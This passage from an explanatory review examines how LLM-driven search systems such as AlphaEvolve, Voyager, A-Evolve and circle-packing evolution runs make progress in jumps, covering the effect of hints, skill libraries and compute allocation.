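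The choice of mode mattered in the Kakeya needle problem, where the goal is to arrange n thin triangles pointing in different directions so that they overlap and cover as little area as possible. In search mode, AlphaEvolve beat a known construction by the mathematician Uri Keich within five to ten steps, or about one to two hours, without any hints. In generalizer mode, it fell short of Keich's construction for large n until the researchers suggested starting from that construction in the prompt. The resulting programs did badly when n was just above a power of two, and the researchers had to prompt again to reduce this weakness.

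Novikov and colleagues suspect that evolving programs that construct an object directly works better for symmetric solutions, because these have short descriptions, and that evolving programs that search for the object works better for irregular ones. The second autocorrelation constant, which measures how closely a function convolved with itself can resemble a flat-topped block, fits this view. The function that gives the value 0.961 has 50,000 steps of irregular height, and it seems unlikely to have a short formula.

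The two modes also produce different score curves. According to Novikov and colleagues, early search programs make large gains from crude starting points, and later ones specialize in fine adjustments to a nearly optimal object. Improvements should therefore tend to shrink as a run goes on, even while the programs keep changing their methods. A program in generalizer mode has no earlier object to improve, so its score reflects the quality of its method. A large improvement is therefore better evidence of a new algorithm family than it would be in search mode.

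### Hints, smoother scores and extra parameters

The clearest effect of a hint was in the search for small Nikodym sets. In a plane with q² points, where q is a perfect square, a set is Nikodym if every point of the plane has a line through it that lies entirely in the set, except perhaps at that point. Without hints, AlphaEvolve could leave only about q log q points out of the set. Georgiev and colleagues then repeated the experiment but told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible. It immediately found sets of that type, though with a smaller constant, and later matched the known result. For q near 10,000, ignoring constants, this raises the number of points left out from about 92,000 to a million.

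The hint did not describe a method. It may have helped the model recall the published construction or led it to abandon an approach that looked finished. Either way, nothing in the first experiment's archive indicated that one sentence from a user would end the plateau.

The hint for the difference bases problem did contain a method. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, and its score is the square of the set's size, divided by n. Without expert advice, AlphaEvolve did not beat the record of 2.6571. After the researchers showed it code for a classical construction called Singer difference sets, it lowered the record to 2.6390. The researchers supplied the new family of algorithms, and AlphaEvolve found how to get better results from it.

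A quick AlphaEvolve experiment raised the bound on the second autocorrelation constant from 0.88922 to 0.8962. Two other mathematicians, Boyer and Li, then reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods. After seeing this result, Georgiev and colleagues ran their own experiment for longer. Within a few hours AlphaEvolve also switched to gradient-based methods, and it eventually reached 0.961. Its second gain, from 0.8962 to 0.961, was more than nine times its first. This gain followed both the change of method and the researchers' decision to continue a search they had stopped. It is unclear from their account whether the prompt mentioned gradients.

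Users can also make progress visible by changing the score. In the kissing number problem, the natural score is the number of spheres, which is a whole number. The researchers instead fixed that number and measured how much the spheres overlapped. The total overlap can fall gradually towards zero, even though the record still moves from 592 to 593 in one step. In a problem about cylinders that all touch each other, they similarly replaced the number of touching cylinders with a score based on distances, and the search became faster and more successful. A falling overlap does not guarantee a new record, because it may level off above zero if the arrangement is impossible.

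Sometimes the record depends mostly on how many parameters the user allows. One approach to the uncertainty principle builds a function from a chosen number of double roots. Going from six roots to ten lowered the bound by 0.0005, from 0.3283 to 0.3278. The eleventh root lowered it by another 0.0036 and the twelfth by 0.0026. The researchers set the number of roots for each search, so the apparent plateau and jump reflect their choices as well as AlphaEvolve's performance.

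These are single cases rather than controlled trials, so a second attempt might have done better by luck, even without the hint. But Georgiev and colleagues report that insightful expert advice almost always led to significantly better results, and that specialists in a problem always did much better than other users.

### When users revise the problem

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied how people use AlphaEvolve by giving 11 mathematicians access to it for three months. The mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments, an average of about 210 each. Users would run an experiment, find that they had not specified what they wanted, and revise the problem statement or the evaluator, a process the study calls "intentmaking".

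For kissing numbers, experts at Google DeepMind found that search mode, in which the points and the search program improve together, worked better than the obvious approach of asking for a set of points. They spent many months of trial and error finding such reformulations. The team then built the lessons into an assistant that helps new users set up experiments, added a short test before the full run, and had another language model check each set-up for known ways to cheat the evaluator.

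Bäuerle and colleagues observe that in most graphs, the best score improves quickly at first and slowly later. Record theory predicts frequent early improvements even when proposals never get better, so this shape alone is weak evidence of how well a search is working. Bäuerle and colleagues also describe runs in which the score rose slowly by chance, without real progress.

If users revise the set-up between runs, some of the largest jumps will occur between experiments rather than within them. The joined curves of 20 successive experiments on one problem would show a step wherever a revision helped. However, the study is qualitative and doesn't measure what share of the mathematicians' gains came from such revisions.

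Some problems take a lot of work to formulate before a search can begin. Georgiev and colleagues mention a result in complexity theory by Nagda and colleagues, who used AlphaEvolve to prove limits on approximation algorithms, including those for a group of problems called MAX-k-CUT. MAX-4-CUT is the problem of dividing the points of a network into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between different groups. The new bound of 0.987 means that no fast algorithm can guarantee 98.7% of the maximum number of such connections, unless P = NP. An evaluator can't test a claim about all possible algorithms, so people first have to show that a suitable finite structure would imply the claim. AlphaEvolve can then search for that structure.

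### A record that fell in visible steps

On engineering problems, the headline score is often a running time, which can show partial progress. Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, used AlphaEvolve to speed up a form of encryption that allows calculations on data without decrypting it. The search used 100 of Google's TPU chips, which are built for AI workloads, and found its improvements within 24 hours. The researchers list three changes to the slowest part of one encryption scheme:

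| Change | Time before | Time after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process eight loop steps together and reuse loaded data | 10 ms | 7.8 ms | 22% |
| Split a large block of data so that loading overlaps with calculation | 7.8 ms | 6.3 ms | 19% |
| Remove an unnecessary conversion between number formats | 6.3 ms | 3.5 ms | 44% |

The last change in the list had the largest effect, though it is the simplest to describe. It works because the values lie between 0 and 255, a range the chip's existing number format can represent. The encryption algorithm stayed the same, as the researchers intended. Their prompts steered the search towards better implementations rather than new algorithms, and supplied a pool of possible strategies. A large jump therefore doesn't require a new algorithm family. The sizes of the first two gains also didn't suggest that the third would be about twice as large.

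### How often a run succeeds

Most AlphaEvolve records are published as a final value, without the distribution of results over repeated runs. The best exception is the first autocorrelation constant, for which Georgiev and colleagues ran 100 experiments with two parallel threads, 40 with five, 20 with ten and 10 with twenty. Experiments with more threads reached a given score sooner but needed more model calls in total.

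If the hazard were constant, the expected number of calls would be the same for any number of threads. The extra calls suggest that proposals build on recent results, which parallel threads can't fully use. The results were noisy, but they suggest that progress on this problem was cumulative rather than a series of independent draws.

The same researchers compared 50 experiments with a cheap model and 20 with an expensive one. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls to reach the same result, but each call cost one-fifteenth to one-thirtieth as much, so the total cost was roughly 7 to 15 times lower. The gap in calls tended to widen on harder problems, and for Nikodym sets the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Some runs with the strongest models did better when a cheaper model made occasional proposals, perhaps because it suggested different approaches. A success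 rate measured with one model is therefore a poor guide to another's, especially on a hard problem.

The lack of published distributions across runs also limits comparisons with other systems. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmarks, but the comparison used AlphaEvolve's reported results, not new runs. The comparison would look the same whether AlphaEvolve reached one of those values in nine runs out of ten or in one out of a hundred.

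## Voyager and agents that store skills

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve keep many programs that compete at the same task. An agent with a skill library keeps programs for different tasks, and its later programs can call earlier ones. One new program can therefore make many other tasks achievable, so the agent's abilities can rise in steps in a way that isn't available to a search for a single better score. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) described an influential early example, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft.

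### How Voyager learns a skill

Minecraft sets no fixed goal. Players gather materials in a large, randomly generated world and make tools that let them gather better materials. Voyager plays by having OpenAI's GPT-4 write JavaScript programs that control the character through commands such as mining a block or crafting an item. As it plays, Voyager changes its library of skills and its record of completed and failed tasks. Its underlying software and the language model stay the same, unlike in agents that rewrite their own code.

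Voyager learns each skill in a cycle:

1. **Curriculum.** GPT-4 chooses the next task. Its prompt describes the character's possessions and surroundings, lists earlier successes and failures, and asks for something new that isn't too hard yet.
2. **Retrieval.** The system finds the five stored skills whose text descriptions best match a rough plan for the task.
3. **Writing.** GPT-4 writes a program for the task and can reuse the retrieved skills. The game then runs it.
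4. **Self-verification.** A second GPT-4 instance checks the character's new state and decides whether the task succeeded. If it failed, GPT-4 revises the program using this critique, messages from the game and any error messages. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on and may try the task again later.
5. **Storage.** A successful program enters the library under a description written by GPT-3.5.

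The evaluator is partly a language model that answers yes or no, and it makes mistakes. For example, it sometimes failed to recognize spider string as evidence that the character had killed a spider.

### From wood to diamond

For one experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote out ten tasks that lead to a diamond: mine three logs, craft a crafting table, craft a wooden pickaxe, mine 11 cobblestone, craft a stone pickaxe, craft a furnace, mine three iron ore, smelt the ore, craft an iron pickaxe, and mine a diamond.

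The game's recipes explain the quantities. According to the rules in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), a stone pickaxe takes three cobblestone and a furnace takes eight, for a total of 11. An iron pickaxe takes three iron ingots and two sticks. The order matters because the player needs a wooden pickaxe to get anything from stone, a stone pickaxe to get anything from iron ore, and an iron pickaxe to get diamonds. With up to three diamonds and some sticks, the player can then make any diamond tool.

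Voyager's programs encode some of these dependencies as function calls. Its skill for smelting five pieces of raw iron first checks the character's inventory for a furnace. If there is none, it calls the skill for crafting one, so GPT-4 doesn't have to solve that problem again.

### The 2023 results

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, for up to 160 prompting iterations per run. Voyager collected 63 different items on average, 3.3 times as many as the best of the older agents they adapted for comparison. Only one of those agents, AutoGPT, made any tools. The table gives the average number of iterations to reach each tool level.

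| Tool level | Voyager | Voyager without its library | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 6 | 7 | 92 |
| Stone | 11 | 9 | 94 |
| Iron | 21 | 29 | 135 |
| Diamond | 102 (one run of three) | Not reached | Not reached |

Voyager therefore reached wooden tools 15.3 times as fast as AutoGPT, stone tools 8.5 times as fast and iron tools 6.4 times as fast. These ratios are less certain than they look. The paper counts all three AutoGPT runs as successes up to iron, but its list of items from one run contains no tools. It also reports a spread of ±103 around the average of 135, but the standard deviation could have been at most about 43 if all three runs had finished within 160 iterations.

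The run that made a diamond tool, a sword, collected 67 items, while the other two collected 63 and 58. The item count therefore barely distinguishes the run that reached the highest level. All three runs made an iron pickaxe, but only the list from the run that made the sword includes items that must be mined with one, such as gold and diamonds.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues put Voyager in a new world with no possessions and asked it to make a diamond pickaxe. Using the skill library from its earlier exploration, it succeeded in all three attempts, after 19 iterations on average. The long wait at the iron level during free exploration was therefore probably due less to missing ability than to the tasks the curriculum chose and the ores the character happened to find.

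The researchers also tested Voyager with parts removed or replaced. Replacing the curriculum with a random choice among 101 items reduced the number of items discovered by 93%, because some tasks were too hard when attempted out of order. Removing self-verification reduced the number by 73%. Without the skill library, Voyager's progress tended to level off in the later part of the run.

The evidence that the library let Voyager accomplish things it otherwise couldn't is weaker. Voyager reached the diamond level in one of three runs with the library and in none of three without it. Even if the library made no difference, a single success among the six runs would have a 50% chance of occurring in a run with the library. In the new-world test, which had four target items and three attempts at each, Voyager succeeded 12 times out of 12 with the library and 11 times out of 12 without it. The clearest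 benefit was speed, since Voyager needed 22% to 47% fewer iterations with the library.

### Why one skill can open a whole level

A small dependency graph shows how steady learning can produce sudden gains. Each arrow below leads from a prerequisite to what it makes possible:

```
wood → crafting table → wooden pickaxe → cobblestone
cobblestone → stone pickaxe → iron ore
cobblestone → furnace
iron ore + furnace → iron ingot → iron pickaxe → diamond
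```

The table below shows how many of 26 further items an agent could obtain as it learned these ten skills one at a time. The items are four simple wooden items, four stone tools, two ores that need a stone pickaxe, ten items that need iron, two ores that need an iron pickaxe, and four diamond tools.

| Skills stored | Newest skill | Further items within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mine wood | 0 |
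| 2 | Craft a crafting table | 4 |
| 3 | Craft a wooden pickaxe | 4 |
| 4 | Mine cobblestone | 8 |
| 5 | Craft a stone pickaxe | 10 |
| 6 | Craft a furnace | 10 |
| 7 | Mine iron ore | 10 |
| 8 | Smelt iron | 20 |
| 9 | Craft an iron pickaxe | 22 |
| 10 | Mine a diamond | 26 |

The library grows by one skill per row, but the number of items the agent can reach stays at ten for three rows and then doubles. An agent with nine of the ten skills, missing only the one for crafting a furnace, could reach only ten of the 26 items.

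*Orak* (2025) is a benchmark that tests language models on video games. Three commercial models made six of its eight Minecraft targets, including a diamond pickaxe, but not the enchanting table or the nether portal. Six open-source models made none, not even the crafting table, which much of the rest depends on. The lack of that early skill may partly explain why models made either most of the targets or none.

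Agents can also speed up by applying what they know about one item to similar ones. *Experience Transfer for Multimodal LLM Agents in Minecraft Game* (2026) describes an agent that unlocks items slowly at first and then in an "explosive" burst, which the paper attributes to a growing ability to learn. Part of the burst could come from the game, since smelting iron unlocks many items at once even for an agent that learns no faster. But the other agents in the comparison progressed more slowly, so the game's recipes alone don't explain the result.

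### Tool levels and best-so-far scores

Plotted over time, the highest tool level looks like a best-so-far score, but in Minecraft the chance of a jump isn't constant. In the rare-family model, every proposal has the same chance of producing the jump, whereas the Minecraft agent can't craft a tool of the next level until it has all the prerequisites.

Suppose the agent still has to learn three skills in order, and each attempt at the next one succeeds with probability 1/10. Its chance of learning all three within ten attempts is 7%. If only one skill is missing, the chance is 65%. The tool level is the same in both cases, but someone who knows the graph can check the library to see how many skills are missing. The graph also shows how many items the next level contains, which gives some idea of the jump's size as well as its timing.

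This works because Minecraft's recipes are fixed and public. Wang and colleagues note that even GPT-3.5 had learned the game's mechanics well. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) goes further by recording each skill's prerequisites. For instance, its entry for crafting a stone pickaxe lists the skills for mining wood, mining stone and placing a crafting table.

An open mathematical problem may have prerequisites too. A program might need two ideas together before either one improves its score, and an archive could collect the first during a plateau. The score curve can therefore have the same shape as the Minecraft curve, and either can stay flat while the search makes progress. But the prerequisites a Minecraft agent still lacks can be listed, while nobody knows in advance which ideas an open mathematical problem requires. The FunSearch team recognized the symmetry behind its later capacity bounds only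 after reading a program that had already set a record. Counting the useful ideas in the archive would have required knowing which ideas were useful.

### Stored skills that don't help

Later systems apply the same approach outside games. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes functions, written instructions and folders of files that serve as skills for web browsing, software work and mobile apps. These settings often lack Minecraft's quick and clear feedback, so an agent may store a skill that doesn't work.

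In *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with skills, human-curated skills raised the share of tasks passed by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points on three combinations of model and software. When the agents wrote their own skills before attempting the tasks, they scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) found a similar contrast on financial tasks, where curated skills raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528 and self-written ones raised it only to 0.371.

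Some of the gains on SkillsBench also come from how it is scored. Zhang and Long (2026) audited the benchmark in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* and found three tasks with problems in their grading or definitions. Skills appeared to raise results on those tasks by an average of 74.6 points, about four times the 18.7-point average across all tasks.

Testing appears to determine whether self-written skills help. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, points out that Voyager could check its programs by running them in the game, while the agents in SkillsBench wrote skills without repeated testing. *Skill∞* (2026) supports this explanation. Its system refines skills automatically and accepts a fix only if a new attempt makes progress on the failure the fix was meant to correct. With this rule and other refinements, the system passed 60.7% of SkillsBench tasks, more than with human-curated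 skills.

### A-Evolve and a method that levelled off

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared two ways of learning from experience on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps such as email and music players. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) extracts reusable workflows from past attempts. The researchers' own method, A-Evolve, uses a second language model to diagnose failures, plan changes and write new tools and skills, which it stores only if they pass checks.

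The researchers developed the stored material on 50 training tasks and tested it on another 50. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 32% of the test tasks without stored experience, 46% with AWM and 64% with A-Evolve. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 86%, 88% and 90%, so A-Evolve's lead over AWM shrank from nine tasks to one.

Lin and colleagues then gave the methods between one and 12 update steps, each based on ten task attempts, again with Haiku doing the tasks. A-Evolve kept improving across the range, while AWM levelled off early. Test scores can fall after a bad update, so a steady rise is better evidence of learning than it would be in a curve of best-so-far scores, which cannot fall. Still, the test is small enough that one task is worth two percentage points, and Lin and colleagues were testing their own method in a paper that argues for this approach.

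The case studies suggest that AWM stopped improving because it kept adding fragments of old attempts to a single file, including passwords and note numbers that were useless for other tasks. After the 50 training tasks, A-Evolve had 16 skills, four tools and four knowledge entries. In one example, an agent using them finished a task in eight steps. The AWM agent took 29 steps and still didn't complete it perfectly.

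A-Evolve's first update step brought a substantial gain, perhaps partly because many tasks shared a prerequisite. Agents often logged in to an app but then didn't send the access token that proved they had. The resulting error appeared in 18 of 20 training tasks. A-Evolve wrote a tool that stores the token and supplies it automatically, which removed this obstacle from many otherwise unrelated tasks.

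### What library statistics can predict

None of these studies predicts a new capability from statistics of the skill library. The closest is *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), which measures how often a model picks the right skill from libraries of 5 to 200. Accuracy rises slightly up to about 20 skills and then falls. According to the fitted curves, it drops to half its maximum at about 84 skills for GPT-4o and 92 for GPT-4o-mini. The curves can be used to forecast when a larger library will cause more selection errors, but not which capabilities the agent will gain next.

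Even that limit depends on how the system presents its skills. In *SkillAlign* (2026), an agent with 1,000 skills available scored 47.9 on simulated household tasks when its prompt contained the skills in full, and 72.1 when the prompt contained compressed versions. A forecast based only on the number of skills would be the same in both cases.

The number of proposed updates can also be misleading. When Lin and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write A-Evolve's updates, it made 25 proposals but added only one tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 21 proposals, added four tools and produced better results. *Reflect After Failure* (2026) uses more informative counts, including how often a skill runs and succeeds, but only to maintain the library, not to forecast new abilities.

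The token error in A-Evolve suggests a more promising statistic, the number of failed tasks that share a cause. This count pointed to a valuable missing skill before that skill existed, but it could not be used to predict how many tasks the fix would complete, because removing one obstacle may reveal another. To test such forecasts, researchers would need to first record the shared causes, then predict which tasks each fix will make solvable, and compare the predictions with later runs. The fixed task sequences in *MC-EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for self-improving Minecraft agents, would suit this test because they include a chain of 19 tasks on mining progressively better ores.

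## Circle packing: one jump followed across many runs

To test a forecast of a jump, researchers need many runs of the same search and a record of the programs in each run. Circle packing comes closer to providing both than most tasks. Several groups use it as a standard test, and Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, repeated it ten times under identical conditions and read the programs to find out why the score rose when it did. The decisive jump came when the language model stopped writing programs that place circles in a fixed pattern and wrote one that calls a numerical optimizer. This change came on the 13th call to the model in one run and on the 438th in another.

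### The task and two ways to solve it

The task is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles must not overlap or extend outside the square. A solution is a list of 78 numbers (two coordinates and a radius for each circle), and an evaluator can check it almost instantly.

Before AlphaEvolve, the best known sum was 2.634. AlphaEvolve raised it to 2.63586, and *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) raised it to 2.63598. *ThetaEvolve* then reported a gain of less than a millionth. The evaluator's rules matter for differences this small, because OpenEvolve's evaluator allows overlaps of up to a millionth and AlphaEvolve's allows none. *ThetaEvolve* therefore shrank its circles slightly to satisfy the stricter rule.

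These records all lie within 0.002 of the old one. The jump inside a run is more than 200 times as large, because most runs start far below the record, with circles in neat rows. Six circles of radius 1/12 fit side by side across the square, and the radii of 26 such circles add up to 2.167. A grid of 25 circles of radius 0.1, with one small circle in a gap, gives 2.541. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) got the same value to three decimals when they ran OpenEvolve for 300 generations with two commercial models, so their run may have ended on this grid, which is simple enough to draw by hand.

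An optimizer treats the circles' positions and sizes as unknowns. If the centres are fixed, finding the radii with the largest sum is a linear program, a type of problem that computers can solve exactly. For each of the 325 pairs of circles, the two radii can't add up to more than the distance between the centres, and no radius can exceed the distance from its circle's centre to the nearest wall. If the centres can move too, the problem has many local optima, but general-purpose routines such as SLSQP, from the Python library scipy, can still improve all 78 coordinates and radii together from a reasonable starting layout.

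Programs written after the jump often combine several such methods. *EvoAlloc* (2026) prints one that tries several starting layouts, moves the centres by simulated annealing (random changes, with harmful ones allowed less and less often), and then sets the radii with a linear program. ShinkaEvolve's record program starts from a spiral and combines SLSQP with annealing.

### A jump at call 13 and a jump at call 438

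Xing and colleagues looked most closely at runs that used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to propose programs. In each run, they called the model 512 times in sequence, each time asking it to improve the best program so far. The new program replaced the old one only if it scored higher. The researchers divided each sum of radii by 2.635, so a score of 1 matches AlphaEvolve's result.

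| | Run 10 | Run 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First accepted program with an optimizer | Call 13 | Call 438 |
| Score just before | 0.558 | 0.822 |
| Score just after | 0.840 | 0.983 |
| Later progress | 0.998 by call 24 | Still below 0.99 at the end |

The other runs also finished above 0.99, all with programs that call scipy. Programs without an optimizer never scored above about 0.89.

Run 6 had two long plateaus. Its score rose from 0.36 to 0.67 in the first 88 calls and stayed there for 233 calls. It then rose to 0.79 and, within a few calls, to 0.82, where it stayed for another 110 calls. A score of 0.82 corresponds to a sum of the radii of 2.167, the total for 26 circles of radius 1/12. If the program used rows of six equal circles, as this match suggests, no adjustment to its constants could have raised the score. The two improvements shortly before the second plateau did not indicate that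 the jump was near.

The size of the jump depended on the programs immediately before and after it. Run 6 gained only 0.16 because it had improved its pattern before the jump. Run 10 gained 0.28, even though its first optimizer program was worse than run 6's.

The difference in timing could be pure chance. With a constant hazard, as in the rare-family model, the longest of ten waits is on average 2.9 times the mean wait. The longest wait here, 438 calls in run 6, would therefore be normal if the mean were about 150, and one run in twelve would then succeed within 13 calls. Ten runs are too few to tell whether the hazard was constant.

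### Smooth averages and stalled runs

The full study by Xing and colleagues covers four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. It includes two geometric tasks besides circle packing. In MinMaxDist, the goal is to place 16 points in a plane so that the closest pair is as far apart as possible relative to the farthest pair. In the Heilbronn task, the goal is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

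In the main sweep, each run had a budget of 8 to 512 calls, or at most 128 for the two smallest models. The researchers split each budget between generations and candidates per generation in different ways and ran every setting with ten random seeds. For each budget, they then took the best average score among these splits.

This best average rose smoothly with compute for every model, with "no phase transitions or reversals". Larger models did better per call, but much of their advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for the compute each call used. On MinMaxDist, the curves for the three larger Qwen3 models nearly coincided. More calls did not always make up for using a small model. Llama-3.1-8B averaged only 0.25 on the Heilbronn task even with its best division of 512 calls, compared with 0.67 for Qwen3-8B.

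With 512 sequential calls to Qwen3-8B, every circle-packing run ended with a high score, but several runs on the other two tasks stalled at low scores until the budget ran out. Final scores on MinMaxDist ranged from 0.58 to about 0.96 and averaged 0.82.

### Depth, breadth and a formula for the average

A budget of C calls can go into many generations with few candidates (depth) or few generations with many candidates (breadth). Xing and colleagues summarize the effect of this choice with a formula:

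log(1 − V) = β₀ + a log T + b log N + c log T log N

- V is the average best score of a run, so 1 − V is the remaining gap to AlphaEvolve's result.
- T is the number of generations and N is the number of candidates per generation, so C = T × N.
- β₀ is the fitted logarithm of the gap after a single call.
- a is the effect of more generations when each has one candidate.
- b is the effect of more candidates when there is one generation.
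- c is the interaction. If it is negative, depth and breadth make each other more effective.

The logarithms are natural, and the researchers estimated the four coefficients separately for each model and task. For Qwen3-8B on circle packing, a is −0.602, so doubling the number of generations reduces the gap by about 34% with one candidate per generation (N = 1). The interaction coefficient, c, is −0.027, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On MinMaxDist, c is −0.106, and doubling the generations reduces the gap by only 13% with one candidate per generation but by 33% with 32. The formula predicts the smallest gap on that task when 512 calls are divided into about 15 generations of 33 candidates.

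The table compares the formula with the average scores that Qwen3-8B actually reached with 512 calls at the two extremes.

| Task | 512 generations of one: formula | Measured | One generation of 512: formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.956 | 0.989 |
| MinMaxDist | 0.849 | 0.820 | 0.909 | 0.944 |
| Heilbronn | 0.812 | 0.644 | 0.366 | 0.339 |

The formula correctly predicts which extreme is better, but its predicted scores can be far off, as on the Heilbronn task with 512 generations. For a single call on that task, it gives −0.81, although scores can't be negative. The circle-packing values in the table are extrapolations, because the researchers fitted the formula only to averages below 0.97.

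Xing and colleagues call the formula "a descriptive summary, not a predictive law". Its coefficients differ between tasks, and it is unclear whether the same form would fit a new task. For Llama on circle packing, it explains only a third of the variation. Because it describes averages, it can't be used to predict when a single run will jump.

### One good family, proposed at different rates

Xing and colleagues suggest that the tasks favour different divisions of the budget because each task has one family of algorithms that scores well, and a model proposes that family at a different base rate on each task. If the family is rare, a generation with many candidates is more likely to include an example of it, which later generations can then refine. At a base rate of 5%, for example, a first generation of 32 candidates has an 81% chance of including the family, compared with 5% for a single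 candidate.

On MinMaxDist, the good family for Qwen3-8B was a simple construction rather than an optimizer. It places five points on an inner circle and 11 on an outer one, scores 0.9603, and takes about fifteen lines of code. Of the ten sequential runs, the three that reached this level used the construction without an optimizer. Six of the other seven ended with programs that called scipy and got stuck in poor local optima. On average, accepted programs that called scipy scored 0.35 higher than those that didn't on circle packing, but 0.14 lower on MinMaxDist.

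One of the six runs accepted five optimizer programs in its first eight calls, reached 0.675, and made no progress in the remaining 504. The model never wrote a correct version of the two-circle construction, although in another run it did so by call 19. The acceptance rule can't explain this plateau, since a correct version would have replaced the current program immediately. Each call showed the model the current program, so an early optimizer may have led it to propose more optimizers. In that case, the base rate depends on the parent program as well as the task, and the hazard falls once a run has accepted programs from the wrong family.

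The Heilbronn runs show that using scipy isn't enough to identify a program as part of the good family. One run scored zero for 42 calls, then found a valid arrangement and climbed from 0.24 to 0.95 in 13 small steps. Its final program used SLSQP with strict limits that kept the points inside the triangle. Another run used a different scipy routine with a fixed penalty for points outside. Its score stayed at 0.26 for 466 calls, during which all but one of the new programs scored zero. Someone watching for the first use of an optimizer would have expected both runs to succeed.

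The explanation has two weaknesses. Xing and colleagues infer the base rates from case studies rather than counting how often each model proposes each family. Also, the best family on a task may depend on the model. The two-circle construction can't score above 0.9603, yet Qwen3-14B averaged 0.995 on MinMaxDist with OpenEvolve's method of selecting parents, so there must be a better family that the smaller model rarely or never used well.

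### How a hint changes the timing

The prompts provide further evidence about base rates. OpenEvolve's circle-packing prompt asks for a program that places each circle in a specific position, "rather than an iterative search algorithm", which steers the model away from the family of programs that works. Xing and colleagues used the same prompt for their sequential runs, so the model was doing roughly what the prompt asked for during those 437 calls in run 6.

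The ShinkaEvolve prompt in the study instead suggests refining the centres with scipy.optimize. CodeEvolve's prompt lists nearly the same strategies, including numerical refinement, but doesn't name the library. With Qwen3-8B and 512 calls, ShinkaEvolve averaged 0.999, OpenEvolve 0.828 and CodeEvolve 0.769.

The hint also seems to have made the jump happen earlier. ShinkaEvolve reliably passed 0.95 after 45 generations, while the greedy search, which always builds on the best program, needed 152 with OpenEvolve's prompt. Both ended with nearly the same average score. Xing and colleagues say the hint affects when a promising family appears. Parent selection also matters, because OpenEvolve used the same prompt as the greedy search but never reliably reached 0.95.

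The systems also differ in how they edit programs and choose parents, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the hint. Gideoni and colleagues ran a cleaner test by giving ShinkaEvolve two prompts and keeping everything else the same. All three runs with the default prompt, which suggests scipy and other strategies, reached the record value, compared with one of three runs with a prompt that gave minimal advice. If the prompts made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the default prompt would occur 20% of the time, so the result supports the other evidence but isn't conclusive.

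The same default prompt made two simpler search methods slightly worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that its designers wrote it to prevent ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes, which other methods may not make. Prompt wording may also have hurt some of the MinMaxDist runs. OpenEvolve's prompt for that task recommends both regular polygons and scipy.optimize, and the runs that settled on scipy.optimize did badly. A base rate estimated with one prompt may therefore be useless after the user changes a single line of it.

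### Moving calls between parallel runs

If some runs stall by chance, a user can start several and give more calls to the promising ones. Xing and colleagues' system, BaSE, does this with an algorithm called a multi-armed bandit. BaSE usually starts ten runs and gives each one call. After that, it gives more calls to runs with high scores, but also some to runs that have had few calls, because their potential is still uncertain.

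Across eight combinations of model and task, BaSE averaged 0.898, compared with 0.799 for the best of OpenEvolve, CodeEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, a gain of 12.3% with the same number of calls. Choosing among the ten runs at random already gave 0.835, so about a third of the gain came from having several runs, without any judgement about which was promising.

The remaining gain suggests that a run's scores help predict how much it will improve. With Thompson sampling, one of the bandit methods, BaSE reached target scores in about 40% fewer generations than with random choice. But the scores may not show which run is about to jump. In circle packing, a run with a polished pattern may be no more likely to propose an optimizer next than one with a crude pattern. BaSE could still save calls by concentrating on a run after that run has found the optimizer.

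The 12.3% figure also somewhat overstates the gain. It uses the best of three bandit methods for each combination, and more than a third of the gain comes from Llama on the Heilbronn task. In that combination, Thompson sampling averaged 0.44 with four candidates per generation, but only 0.00, 0.13 and 0.09 with one, two and eight. On circle packing with the two Qwen3 models, ShinkaEvolve was already close to 1, so BaSE could add almost nothing.

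### From 150 programs to more than 200,000

ShinkaEvolve found its record packing in a run of 150 generations, which according to Gideoni and colleagues cost about $12. Lange and colleagues designed it to need few evaluations. It favours parents that score well and have few offspring, and it rejects new programs that are nearly identical to old ones without running them. It also shifts calls towards the language models that have recently produced the largest improvements.

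Lange and colleagues describe three phases in the record run. The score rose quickly as the system found ways to optimize the radii, rose more slowly as it added constraint-based methods, and then levelled off as it refined the best solutions through restarts. This run probably made the main jump early because its prompt recommended an optimizer from the start.

At the other extreme, Xing and colleagues cite a ThetaEvolve run with 204,800 candidates. That run was a speed test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in which ThetaEvolve took 5.4 hours and OpenEvolve took 63.6 hours for the same number of programs. ThetaEvolve's record with an 8-billion-parameter model took about 33,000 programs. The table gives the best sums from several runs of different sizes.

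| System | Proposer | Programs generated | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | Several commercial models | 150 | 2.63598 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 512 | 1.26 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 307,200 | 2.18 |
| ThetaEvolve with training | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 102,400 | 2.52 |
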